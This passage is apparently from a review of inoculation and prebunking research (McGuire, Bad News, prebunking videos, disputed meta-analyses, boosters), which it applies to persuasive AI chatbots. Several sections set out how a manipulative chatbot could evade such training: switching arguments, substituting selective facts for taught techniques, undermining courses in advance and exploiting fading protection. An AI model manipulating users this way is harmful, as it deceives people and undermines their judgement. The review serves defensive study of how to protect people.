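Umbrella protection is resistance that extends to arguments the inoculation did not mention. McGuire found none in the experiment with the check-up messages, but two earlier experiments by his group had found substantial protection. In one of them, which Vinson describes, the attack came a week after the defence. The attack alone cut average belief from 13.2 to 5.7. Students who had read refutations of different arguments ended at 8.7, and those who had read refutations of the same arguments did not end significantly higher.

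McGuire attributed the conflict to the delay before the attack. In his view, reading a refuted counterargument makes people realise that their belief is vulnerable, so they look for arguments to support it. This takes time, because they have never had to defend the belief before. If the attack comes within minutes, they have only the refutations they have just read. His explanation fits the table above, where students did well against new arguments if he gave them supporting arguments along with the refutations. It also fits a later experiment in which protection against new arguments was stronger after two days than immediately.

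There is only weak evidence that people gather arguments of their own. In the experiment with the week's delay, students who had read refutations listed somewhat more arguments against the attack, but the difference could easily have been chance. The evidence is better for a simpler explanation, that seeing two arguments on a topic refuted makes other arguments on the same side less impressive. Students with no defence rated the attack's credibility at 53.7 out of 70. Those who had read refutations rated it significantly lower, whether or not the refutations had covered the arguments in the attack.

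The meta-analysis by Banas and Rains is the strongest evidence for umbrella protection. On average, inoculation worked equally well against arguments it had covered and arguments it hadn't. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested attacks on entirely different topics. On two of three such topics, inoculated people changed their attitudes less than a control group did. This seems to have been mainly because they argued back more, silently or otherwise, when the attack came.

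This protection may be less dependable on issues where people have no firm opinion. When Pryor and Steinfatt tested near-neutral beliefs, refuting arguments other than those in the attack helped against an immediate attack but not against one a week later, the reverse of McGuire's pattern. Refuting the arguments used in the attack still helped after a week.

How people practise may matter too. Reading refutations had worked better than writing them when the attack used the refuted arguments, but Vinson reports that in a later experiment by McGuire, students who had to write their own refutations resisted new arguments better than students who had read finished ones. Writing is probably the better exercise against a persuader whose arguments nobody can predict, even though the essays people write are worse than the finished ones.

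### Avoiding dubious sources without resisting them

An inoculation can also change what people choose to read. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and a group of undergraduates tested this in a preregistered experiment on 3,007 Americans, reported in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues). Half of the participants read about an airline. The other half read a warning about "fake experts", people presented as authorities on subjects they have no expertise in. The warning described how the tobacco industry used this tactic against the evidence on smoking, and explained that others use it to mislead people about climate change and genetically modified (GM) food. It therefore taught a technique as well as facts about two issues.

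Participants then chose one of four headlines on each issue. Two cited real experts and two cited unqualified people, such as a farmer or a group of science students. Inoculation raised the share choosing a reliable headline from 63.6% to 73.4% on climate change and from 57.3% to 61.3% on GM food.

The improvement came almost entirely from avoiding the unreliable headlines. People became clearly less willing to click on all four of these, but they became more willing to click on just one of the four reliable headlines. They also became slightly less willing to click on an accurate headline reporting that 90 Nobel laureates considered GM food safe, and rated it as less accurate. Chun and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the laureates for fake experts. If so, they had learned to distrust a kind of headline without learning to check whether the people it cited were qualified.

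In the last part of the experiment, everyone read a misleading article about a petition by supposed experts, on either climate change or GM food. The climate article lowered the accuracy of people's beliefs about climate change by 0.087 points on a four-point scale, and the GM article lowered the accuracy of beliefs about GM food by 0.115. The declines were smaller among inoculated people, at 0.054 and 0.064, but the differences were not statistically significant. Chun and colleagues conclude that inoculation did not measurably protect people from misinformation once they had read it.

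The result is less negative than it sounds, because the articles did so little damage that even a sample of 3,007 was too small to measure the protection precisely. The margins of error include both no protection and complete protection. The experiment does show that understanding the lesson was not enough to make people immune. Nearly 93% of the inoculated group could name the tactic at the end, but the articles still made their beliefs less accurate.

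Avoidance is useful in a news feed, where people can learn something about a source from the headline before they click. In a conversation with an AI, they have already chosen the source. The chatbot can also leave out where its claims come from, so a user who has learned to look for a farmer posing as a geneticist may find nothing suspicious.

### When the persuader can switch arguments

Suppose there are 20 usable arguments against a policy and a course has refuted five of them. A leaflet that uses one argument chosen at random has a 75% chance of using one the course did not cover. A chatbot that tries three different arguments chosen at random has about a 99% chance of using at least one the course did not cover, because the probability that all three are among the refuted five is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or just under 1%.

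A longer course helps less than one might hope:

| Arguments refuted, out of 20 | Chance that one random argument is unrefuted | Chance that at least one of three is unrefuted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |
| 15 | 25% | 60% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |

McGuire used about 600 words to refute two arguments. At that rate, refuting 15 arguments on a single issue would take about 4,500 words. Researchers have shown with election rumours that language models can write refutations quickly, but people still have to read them.

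A real chatbot also doesn't have to choose arguments at random, because it can drop any that the user rebuts. And three arguments is a low estimate, given how many claims the AI made per conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

But the example treats refuted arguments as useless and all the others as fully effective, and umbrella protection makes the second assumption too pessimistic. If refuting five arguments protects people equally well against the other 15, as the average in Banas and Rains suggests, the chatbot gains nothing by switching. McGuire's test with an immediate attack found no protection against unrefuted arguments, and in that case the chatbot would lose nothing by avoiding the refuted five.

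Another of McGuire's experiments with an immediate attack fell between these extremes. According to Vinson, refuting the same arguments removed about 60% of the attack's effect, and refuting different ones removed about 30%. The attack was weak and neither reduction was statistically significant, so the figures are only illustrative. If they applied to all 20 arguments, a persuader that used every argument equally often would lose 37.5% of its effect (a quarter of 60% plus three-quarters of 30%). One that avoided the five refuted arguments would still lose 30%, so switching would recover only a small part of the loss. Most of the course's benefit would come from the umbrella.

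People usually take a course well before they meet a manipulator, and according to McGuire the delay should help. But there are stronger reasons to expect less protection in a chat. McGuire's attacks developed two arguments in 600 words and then stopped, while a chatbot can keep going until something works. The study of untreated topics suggests that protection spreads because people argue back, and a chatbot can reply to what they say. In Tomaino's experiments, people also argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI. Umbrella protection therefore probably reduces the advantage a chatbot gets from switching arguments, but doesn't remove it. None of the inoculation experiments described here measured umbrella protection against a persuader that could reply.

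A course to prepare people for AI that adapts its arguments to them would probably spend less time on extra refutations. McGuire's students resisted unfamiliar arguments when they had also read a positive case for the belief and, in his later experiment, when they had practised writing refutations themselves. Neither method requires predicting which arguments the AI will use.

### Turning people against the inoculation

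Inoculation is itself an attempt to influence people, so an opponent can warn them about it, which researchers call metainoculation. Banas and Miller (2013) tested this with a film promoting conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Inoculation made people more resistant to the film, but less so when they had first read a warning that the inoculation was an attempt to manipulate them.

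Issue-based inoculation is an easy target for such a warning because it openly takes a side. A chatbot could tell a parent that the health agency's leaflet will mention only the weakest objections to a vaccine, then offer what it calls the serious ones. If the leaflet does leave out a strong objection, the warning is partly true and therefore more convincing. The chatbot could also fit the warning to the parent by asking what they think of the agency and building on any distrust they express.

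Timing would limit some manipulators. An assistant that someone uses every day could discredit a course before the person takes it, as in Banas and Miller's experiment. A campaign chatbot that people first use after the course would have to attack lessons they have already learned, which may be harder. No published experiment seems to have tested an AI system doing either.

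## Teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques

A course that refutes particular arguments covers only the arguments its designers thought of. Technique-based inoculation tries to avoid this limitation by teaching people to recognise methods of manipulation on any topic. Someone who has learned how scapegoating works should notice it in a post about immigration or about vaccines, even if the claims are new to them.

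Over a million people have played Bad News, the best-known inoculation game. Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*). There is good evidence that lessons like these help people identify manipulation techniques in a quiz, but researchers disagree about whether they also help people tell reliable information from unreliable.

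### How a game and a video teach a technique

Bad News is a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player acts as someone who spreads fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. Each choice, such as which of several false stories to post, changes a follower meter and a credibility meter. If credibility falls to zero, the player loses.

Players have to use six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. They earn a badge for each one. If they choose a more honest option, the game nudges them back towards the technique. The made-up posts are the weakened dose of misinformation, and using a technique is meant to help players recognise it later.

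Researchers usually test the game by asking people to rate the reliability of headlines or posts from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very) before and after playing. In the first evaluation, players rated the same five items both times. The researchers had invented three false items, each using a technique from the game, and taken two true ones from world news. Ratings of the false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true ones changed by no more than 0.04.

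People don't seem to need to play the villain to learn to recognise manipulation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested a game called Bad Vaxx, in which players meet four characters who spread vaccine misinformation, including a fake expert called Dr. Forge. Some players helped these characters and others tried to stop them. Across three randomised experiments with 2,326 people, trying to stop the characters improved players' ability to tell manipulative posts from other posts by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for helping them.

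Watching a video takes much less effort. Van der Linden and colleagues made a 19-second video for Instagram that appears as an advert among users' Stories. It warns viewers about emotional manipulation on social media and shows them an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as an example of fearmongering. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested longer videos on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts with 1,583 people, and each video made people better at detecting the tactic it covered.

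### Field tests on YouTube and Instagram

In the YouTube field study, Roozenbeek and colleagues bought ads to show videos to Americans who watched political news. One video was about emotional language and the other about false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. Within 24 hours, the researchers asked users to identify the technique in an invented post. People who had seen a video answered correctly about 5–10% more often than a control group.

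Van der Linden and colleagues ran their Instagram test in February 2025. The video reached 375,597 users aged 18 to 34 in the UK. Instagram's advertising tools don't allow random assignment, so the researchers grouped people by birth month. Those born in April, July or October were the comparison group and didn't get the video. One to ten days later, both groups saw a poll with an invented headline and two possible answers, fearmongering or false dilemma.

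Of the 403 people who answered in each group, 59.6% of viewers correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the comparison group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points, although the researchers had probably reached different people from the same two groups. Viewers were also more likely to tap a link to learn more, but very few people in either group did.

The 21-point gap probably overstates the advert's effect. The researchers counted people as trained only if they watched at least half of the video, and 45,285 people did, 12% of those it reached. People who choose to watch a lesson on manipulation may already be better at spotting it. Even if the video caused the whole gap, the average gain among everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points, assuming those who scrolled past learned nothing. The advert was cheap, though, at about 16 cents for each person who watched at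 least half of the video, based on the advertising price the researchers give.

The poll was also a narrow test because it contained a single headline, so someone who would answer "fearmongering" to anything would have got it right. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the poll answered it. Guessing between two answers should give 50%, but the comparison group scored below that and the trained group only about ten points above it. Google's Jigsaw unit, which promotes prebunking, funded the study, and three of its five authors worked for an organisation that helped to design the campaign.

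### Discernment or suspicion

Neither field test could show whether people had become more discerning or just more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tried to separate the two by reanalysing five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. Their measure of discernment is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means guesswork and 1 means perfect judgement. Their measure of suspicion runs from −1, for someone who tends to call everything true, to +1, for someone who tends to call everything false.

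Four of the experiments compared players with a control group that also rated items twice. The table, calculated from Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results, shows how much each group's scores changed.

| Game and number of people | Discernment, players | Discernment, controls | Suspicion, players | Suspicion, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 198 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Bad News, 118 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.07 |
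| Bad News, 110 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Go Viral!, 386 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.03 |

In every experiment, suspicion rose much more among players than among controls. Discernment also rose more among players each time, but only by 0.01 to 0.03, too little to distinguish from chance in experiments of this size. The results show that the games make people more suspicious, but they don't rule out a small improvement in discernment.

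Two larger analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) found that games and videos both improved discernment without increasing suspicion. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reports that prebunking increased suspicion and did not improve discernment. The preprint is a network meta-analysis, which uses control groups to compare several methods, including ones that no experiment tested against each other.

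| Analysis | Evidence on inoculation | Discernment | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | No gain when true and false items were comparable | Increased |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos, 37,025 people | Improved | No change |
| Network meta-analysis | 729 people trained by inoculation, in a main comparison of 19,260 | No change | Increased |

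The preprint has much less evidence on inoculation than its total of 30 experiments and 30,530 people suggests. Most participants were in control groups or received other kinds of help, such as media literacy lessons. Only 729 people in the main comparison received inoculation, according to the supplement to the network meta-analysis. Their estimated gain in d' was 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.127 to 0.144, which includes gains as small as those in the experiments on Bad News. If the usual normal curves apply, a rise from 0.73 to 0.75 on Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's measure equals a rise of about 0.09 in d'.

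The preprint's handling of ratings may also affect its results. It converts every rating into a verdict of true or false. On a scale with an odd number of points, the middle answer is neither, so the preprint treats it as missing and drops people with missing answers. Overall, the analysis lost 28% of participants. Most studies of Bad News use a seven-point scale, and a repeat analysis using only scales with an even number of points included no one who had received inoculation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided this problem by using every point on the scale, but they analysed each experiment separately. Simchon and colleagues pooled their experiments in one statistical model, which makes small gains easier to detect.

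The analysis by Simchon and colleagues has a different weakness, which Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*: all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, combining them won't remove it. Stafford also mentions a 2024 study by an independent team that collected its own data and found more scepticism but no better discernment. Still, he credits Simchon and colleagues with publishing their data and code and preregistering their plan, and says their results moved him back towards thinking inoculation works.

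Both sides have something at stake. Sander van der Linden, a senior author on the favourable analysis, helped to develop Bad News and has received research funding from Google's Jigsaw. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declare no conflict of interest, but they have worked on a rival form of training, in which people practise on many examples instead of learning rules. They did not preregister their reanalysis.

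### Why the choice of test items matters

Much of the disagreement could come from the headlines people rated. In many tests, the researchers wrote the false headlines to use the techniques they had taught. Anyone who learns to distrust those techniques will then seem better at recognising falsehood, even though true stories outside the test use them too.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A group initially judges 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones to be true. After a lesson, its members reject every headline that uses a technique it covered and judge the rest as before. The table assumes that the use of a technique is unrelated to how plausible a headline seemed to them before the lesson.

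| | True items called true | False items called true | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After, if 90% of false and 10% of true items use the technique | 63% | 4% | 2.08 | 0.71 |
| After, if 60% of false and 40% of true items use it | 42% | 16% | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The last two rows involve the same people and the same lesson but different headlines. The lesson looks very successful with one set of headlines, but with the other it has only made people suspicious. Simchon and colleagues and their critics could therefore both be right about the items they analysed.

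In the first evaluation of Bad News, the discernment score rose from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players, but the two true stories it used caused a related problem. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that these stories had been in the news so much that players already gave them nearly the highest possible ratings. A player who became more suspicious of anything unfamiliar would have lowered their ratings of the invented stories but not of the famous true ones, which would look like better discernment.

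Seabrooke and colleagues also re-examined the most favourable result for the game. In an earlier study of 1,002 people recruited through Indian universities, discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Neither average discernment (0.73 before the game and 0.72 after) nor suspicion changed significantly.

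Headline order can't fully explain why the results differ, because the participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't become more discerning either. The new study had enough people to detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a much smaller one. Like the original, it used only two true headlines in each test and had no control group. Seabrooke and colleagues call it an extension of the earlier work rather than a direct replication.

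They also list 14 earlier experiments on Bad News. Six include a statistically significant gain in discernment, but apart from the Indian result, all the gains are below 0.2 standard deviations. In one experiment with 2,558 people, discernment improved only among players who also did exercises with feedback on their answers, and by just 0.06.

The lessons may do little to improve discernment because they focus on signs of falsehood and offer little help in recognising a true story. Seabrooke and colleagues also doubt that the taught features are distinctive of false stories, since reputable newspapers published highly polarised coverage of COVID-19. People without any training already judge headlines better than chance, often by intuition that they can't explain, so a list of rules may add little.

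There is better evidence that people learn to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. In the largest experiment on Bad Vaxx, with 1,079 people chosen to represent the US population, players who tried to stop the manipulators rated manipulative posts 5.71 out of 7 for manipulativeness on average, compared with 5.35 in the control group. Their ratings of neutral posts didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

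### A disputed meta-analysis and its correction

The most often cited evidence for inoculation is *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). It pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, and real information as more credible, by 0.20. If inoculation does make people trust true information more, there is little reason to worry that it makes them suspicious of everything.

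In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that both figures are unreliable. They say that at least 11 of the studies behind each figure should have been excluded, mostly because they measured something else. These studies carried 36% of the weight in the result for misinformation and 41% in the result for real information. They also found data from the wrong experimental groups and implausible estimates of sample size.

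Two weeks before that letter appeared, Lu, Hu and colleagues had published a *Correction* (2025) that explained their methods more fully. For example, when a study reported a single score for true and false items together, they had counted it as a rating of misinformation. When they knew only a study's total sample size, they had split it equally between the two groups. Both rules bear on the complaints, but the *Correction* gave no revised estimates to show what the results would be without these rules. Until someone recalculates the original estimates, they are poor evidence that inoculation increases trust in true news.

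The preprint *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, but it measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. General suspicion would lower both, so more studies with these measures would not show whether people get better at telling misleading content from reliable content. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a separate project that will use signal detection theory to reanalyse the original data from many experiments. In June 2025 they said it was not yet clear whether interventions of this kind improve discernment. The 13 experiments they had gathered by then tested methods such as warning labels and media literacy lessons, not inoculation games.

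### Using the skill without a prompt

Nothing in Wang and colleagues' simulated feeds told people to look for a technique. Each of the four experiments with a video had about 950 participants, who could like or share posts as they normally would. Partway through, a video of about 90 seconds interrupted them, and then they went back to scrolling. Some saw the lesson on emotional language that Roozenbeek and colleagues had used on YouTube, and others saw a video on an unrelated subject such as curling.

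The conditions favoured the lesson, since participants couldn't skip the video and returned to the feed as soon as it ended. Even so, the lesson worked only in the feed with a single kind of manipulation, where it reduced sharing of the manipulative posts by 0.16 standard deviations. An earlier experiment that showed posts one at a time had found a similar effect of 0.21, so scrolling itself may not weaken the lesson much.

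The lesson may have had no effect with real tweets because emotional tweets aren't necessarily manipulative. Wang and colleagues selected the tweets by using software that measures positive and negative language, and someone who had understood the lesson would have no reason to avoid a joyful tweet about a holiday. But this can't explain why the lesson also failed to reduce sharing of emotional posts in the experiment where the researchers mixed clear, invented examples of emotional manipulation with equally clear examples of scapegoating, personal attacks and other tricks.

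Wang and colleagues suggest that a feed with only one kind of manipulation may work as a practice exercise, because the examples remind people of what they have just learned. This fits Pennycook and colleagues' finding that a similar video helped people judge headlines only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy. People may need a reminder when they make the judgement, as well as a lesson beforehand.

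A weakness of the experiments is that people shared little. In the two experiments that used real tweets, the typical participant shared nothing after the video, so there was little sharing for the video to prevent. But the video had no reliable effect on likes or viewing time either.

Van der Linden and colleagues fairly object that a simulated feed doesn't show what people would do on a real one. But their Instagram poll doesn't show this either, because they asked people directly which technique a headline used. The YouTube researchers did the same. Neither study measured whether people went on to believe or share fewer manipulative posts.

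### Recognising manipulation by a chatbot

A chat should suit these lessons better than a feed in one respect, because the user reads one message at a time from one source, without unrelated posts in between. But people usually open a chatbot to get something done, and the conversation contains no cue to look for manipulation techniques.

A greater difficulty is that there may be no technique to recognise. Bad News, Bad Vaxx and the videos mostly teach people to spot features of a message's wording or apparent source. The chatbots in the political experiments described earlier were most persuasive when they gave plausible facts, which need none of these features.

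A persuader can often achieve much the same result without the taught feature:

| What the lesson teaches people to notice | What a chatbot could do instead |
|---|---|
| Frightening language | Give an alarming statistic in a calm tone and leave out the context |
| Fake experts | Quote real experts, but only from one side |
| A choice between two extremes | Compare five options and omit the strongest rival |
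| Attacks on opponents | Never mention that anyone disagrees |

A course could add selective evidence to its list of techniques, but people can't recognise it from the message alone. The word "terrifying" in a headline is a visible warning sign, whereas a list of true facts looks the same whether or not the chatbot has left out facts that support the other side. To notice the omission, people need to know something about the subject already or consult another source.

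The lessons could also help a manipulator who avoids the taught techniques, because people who learn that manipulation sounds emotional or conspiratorial may lower their guard when a message sounds calm. In the largest Bad Vaxx experiment, players who tried to stop the manipulators became more willing to share posts that did not use the taught techniques, by 0.34 standard deviations. That is good if the posts are accurate, but a misleading chatbot that avoids the same techniques might benefit from the same trust. This is only a possibility, since the increase was not statistically significant in either of the smaller experiments and none of the players talked to a chatbot.

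An adaptive chatbot can also abandon any technique that the user notices. If someone objects to a scare story, the chatbot can apologise and offer figures instead, and would probably lose little by doing so.

Lessons on manipulation techniques are more likely to help against cruder persuasion, such as a sales bot that invents a deadline or a political bot that blames a minority for high rents. Such lessons could still be useful, because disparaging other groups was one of the tactics linked to changed beliefs in Google DeepMind's experiments.

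None of the trials described here had people talk to a persuasive chatbot after playing Bad News or watching a prebunking video. The closest evidence comes from Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who found a weak link between scores on a headline test and noticing manipulation in a chat, but their participants had not taken any of these lessons.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a technique lesson or an unrelated video, and then to one of two chatbots arguing for the same policy. The first chatbot would use the techniques from the lesson, and the second would use only selected facts. If the lesson works as intended but doesn't extend to selective evidence, it should make only the first chatbot less persuasive. If both became less persuasive, the researchers would also need the comparison with an honest chatbot described earlier.

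## How long protection lasts and what renews it

People may meet a manipulator weeks or months after a lesson, but many inoculation experiments tested participants within minutes of it. Experiments with longer gaps show that protection fades, mostly in the first week or two. The two main explanations are that people forget what they learned and that they stop feeling any need to defend themselves. A reminder should repeat the lesson if the cause is forgetting, or the warning if it is lost motivation.

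### Forgetting or losing motivation

In McGuire's theory, motivation matters most, because the threat makes people prepare a defence. He even expected protection against unfamiliar arguments to grow at first.

The other explanation is that people resist a trick because they remember what they learned about it, and that they forget this as they forget vocabulary, quickly at first and then more slowly. Rakoen Maertens combined the two explanations in a Cambridge thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022). In this model, motivation helps people learn the lesson, and memory largely determines how long the protection lasts.

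Researchers can test these explanations by measuring memory and motivation to see which better predicts resistance. They can also try to strengthen one without the other and see whether protection recovers. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) did both in five experiments with 11,759 Americans, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

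### How long text, games and videos lasted

The first experiment, with 1,825 people, tested an inoculation text about the scientific consensus on climate change. Participants later read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. The correct answer is 97%. Among people with no training, the average estimate fell from 84% to 80%. Among those who had just read the inoculation text, it rose from 85% to 92%.

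The second experiment had 674 people and used Bad News. The other three used the YouTube study's video about emotional language and had 2,219, 4,821 and 2,220 people. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with untrained people. Of the video experiments, it includes only the last, because that one tested boosters.

| Training | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster on about day 9 |
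|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44, depending on the booster |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each experiment measured something different. For example, the game's score came only from ratings of misleading posts, so the effect that faded could have been general suspicion rather than the ability to tell misleading posts from accurate ones.

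The game experiment also lost many participants. A third of those due back after ten days dropped out, as did 47% of those due back after a month, leaving about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The estimated effect after nine days was 0.24, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.50, so the game may have lost all of its effect or only about a third. Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effects of games seem to fade faster than those of texts, but the plausible range for the text after eight days (0.21 to 0.56) overlaps heavily with the game's.

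Drop-out was high in the other experiments too, reaching 60% in the last video experiment. It was similar across the groups, so comparing them is still reasonable. But people who return for a survey a month later may also remember lessons well, in which case protection would fade faster in the general public.

*Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) found a similar early drop for Bad Vaxx, the vaccine game. The researchers tested each person once, on a random day in the month after playing. The effect averaged 0.76 standard deviations in the first ten days and about 0.3 in each of the next two ten-day periods, when it was no longer significant. Among people who played again on about day ten, the effect was larger, at 0.43 in the second period and 1.13 in the third. These figures are much less precise than the final sample of 3,805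 suggests, because the comparison for the first ten days used about 46 people and the one for the last ten used about 125 people spread over five groups.

None of these experiments found the early growth in protection that McGuire predicted. They don't entirely refute his prediction, though, because it was about arguments the lesson hadn't covered, and the attack in the text experiment was the same petition the lesson had refuted.

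The content of a lesson may also affect how long its protection lasts. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) describes a survey of US voters who read articles refuting election rumours in advance. The articles reduced belief in the rumours and raised confidence in national elections. About two weeks later, only the effect on the rumours remained. A manipulator who wants to spread general distrust could wait for the added confidence to fade and avoid the refuted rumours.

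The Instagram campaign seems to contradict this, because the gap between viewers and non-viewers was as large after five months as at the start. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember. But if the people who chose to watch the advert were already better at spotting fearmongering, the gap would have stayed the same even if they forgot the lesson.

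### A test can act as a booster

The video in the last experiment kept 78% of its effect for a month without a booster. In earlier experiments with the same video, the effect stopped being significant within two weeks. The most likely reason for the difference is that everyone in the last experiment also rated posts straight after watching, which gave them a chance to practise.

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) showed people a training video and had only some of them rate posts immediately afterwards. Two days later, those who had taken the immediate test were 0.42 standard deviations better than untrained people at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, compared with only 0.01 for those who hadn't. A second experiment, using a game, gave very similar results and showed that the immediate test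 strengthened people's memory of the lesson.

Earlier experiments on Bad News fit this pattern. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) reports that the game's effect remained stable for at least three months when researchers tested players regularly. Without regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

Researchers who test the same people repeatedly are therefore partly measuring the effect of their own tests. Most people who see a prebunking advert aren't quizzed afterwards, so their protection may last days rather than months. A trainer, however, can easily add a few practice questions.

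### What the boosters reveal about memory

In the last video experiment, people who had seen the lesson watched a second video about nine days later. Some saw the lesson again, some saw a "memory" video that repeated the explanation of the technique without the warning or emotional music, and some saw a "threat" video with the warning and music but no explanation. A comparison group saw an unrelated video.

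The table shows how much each second video changed memory and motivation, compared with the unrelated video. It also shows how well people then distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones, compared with people who had no training. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Second video | Change in memory | Change in motivation | Protection after 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | | | 0.23 |
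| Threat | 0.10, not significant | 0.02, not significant | 0.26 |
| Lesson repeated | 0.33 | 0.06, not significant | 0.25 |
| Memory | 0.27 | 0.12, not significant | 0.44 |

Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory of the lesson matters most. In all three formats, people who remembered more of it resisted better, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did. Repeating the text or playing a short version of the game improved memory but not motivation.

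The experiment can't show whether extra motivation would have protected people, because the threat video didn't make them more motivated. This weakens the evidence against motivation. John Banas, who reviewed the paper for the journal, wrote in the *Peer Review File* that he doubted the threat video was "ever going to work", because motivated people still need something to think about. The published paper accepts this point.

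The results for the repeated lesson also don't fit the memory explanation well. Repeating the lesson improved memory at least as much as the memory video did, but barely changed protection. Perhaps people learn more from a fresh explanation than from seeing the same video again, or perhaps the 12-question memory test missed the knowledge that matters. The memory video's effect on day 29 was about one and a half times the original lesson's effect on the first day, which suggests that the memory video taught something new or that the estimate is too high by chance.

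Memory and resistance may also be correlated because attentive people both remember more and judge posts better, even if neither ability depends on the other. In the text experiment, memory and resistance were almost the same thing, because the lesson covered the scientific consensus and the test then asked how many scientists agree.

There is good evidence that practising or revisiting a lesson prolongs its effect, and decent but incomplete evidence that memory is the reason. It is also uncertain how much a booster adds. After 29 days, the effect was 0.48 with the text booster and 0.28 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

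### How often people would need a booster

In the text experiment, the effect was 0.739 on the first day, 0.384 (52% of that) after 8 days and 0.281 (38%) after 29 days. If the decline was steady between days 8 and 29, protection fell below half its first-day level on about day 11. By this rough estimate, someone who repeated the lesson every ten days, or about 36 times a year, would stay above half.

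This assumes that protection fades just as fast after the second lesson as after the first, which seems too pessimistic. Among people who reread the text on about day 8, the effect was still 0.475 three weeks later, or 64% of the original. The same steady decline would leave about 0.32, or 43%, three weeks after a single reading. A gap of three weeks, or about 17 sessions a year, therefore looks safe after the first booster. Later gaps might be longer still if each repetition slows forgetting further.

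The margins of error are wide enough to change the schedule, because protection could have fallen below half within the first week or stayed above half for the whole month. Nobody in these five experiments received more than one booster, so the effect of further boosters is unknown. In their reply to reviewers, Maertens and colleagues called it "very likely" that the effects would last for many months with more than five boosters, but they have not tested this.

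### When the manipulator is an assistant people use every day

In these experiments, trained people faced fixed material, such as a petition or a set of posts, at a time the researchers chose. No published trial seems to have trained people and then had an AI assistant try to influence them for weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some evidence about repeated contact because it recorded people discussing one topic with the same chatbot over four weeks, but it studied persuasion, not training. The effect of daily contact on trained people can therefore only be inferred.

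An everyday assistant could benefit from fading protection without knowing when its user took a course. Based on the text experiment's figures, manipulation attempts spread evenly over the month after the course would face a little over half of the first-day protection on average, compared with 38% if they all came at the end of the month.

Persuasion also fades, and at a similar rate in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But an assistant can try again every time the user opens it, while a trainer has to persuade people to come back. This advantage may be small, since the covert arguments in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* did not become more effective over time.

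Daily contact might even help some users, because if practice strengthens a lesson, each manipulative reply they notice could work as a small booster. However, Capewell and colleagues asked people to judge posts, and a chatbot wouldn't ask its users to judge its replies. People who notice nothing get no practice, so daily use could maintain protection for the most alert users while everyone else's fades.

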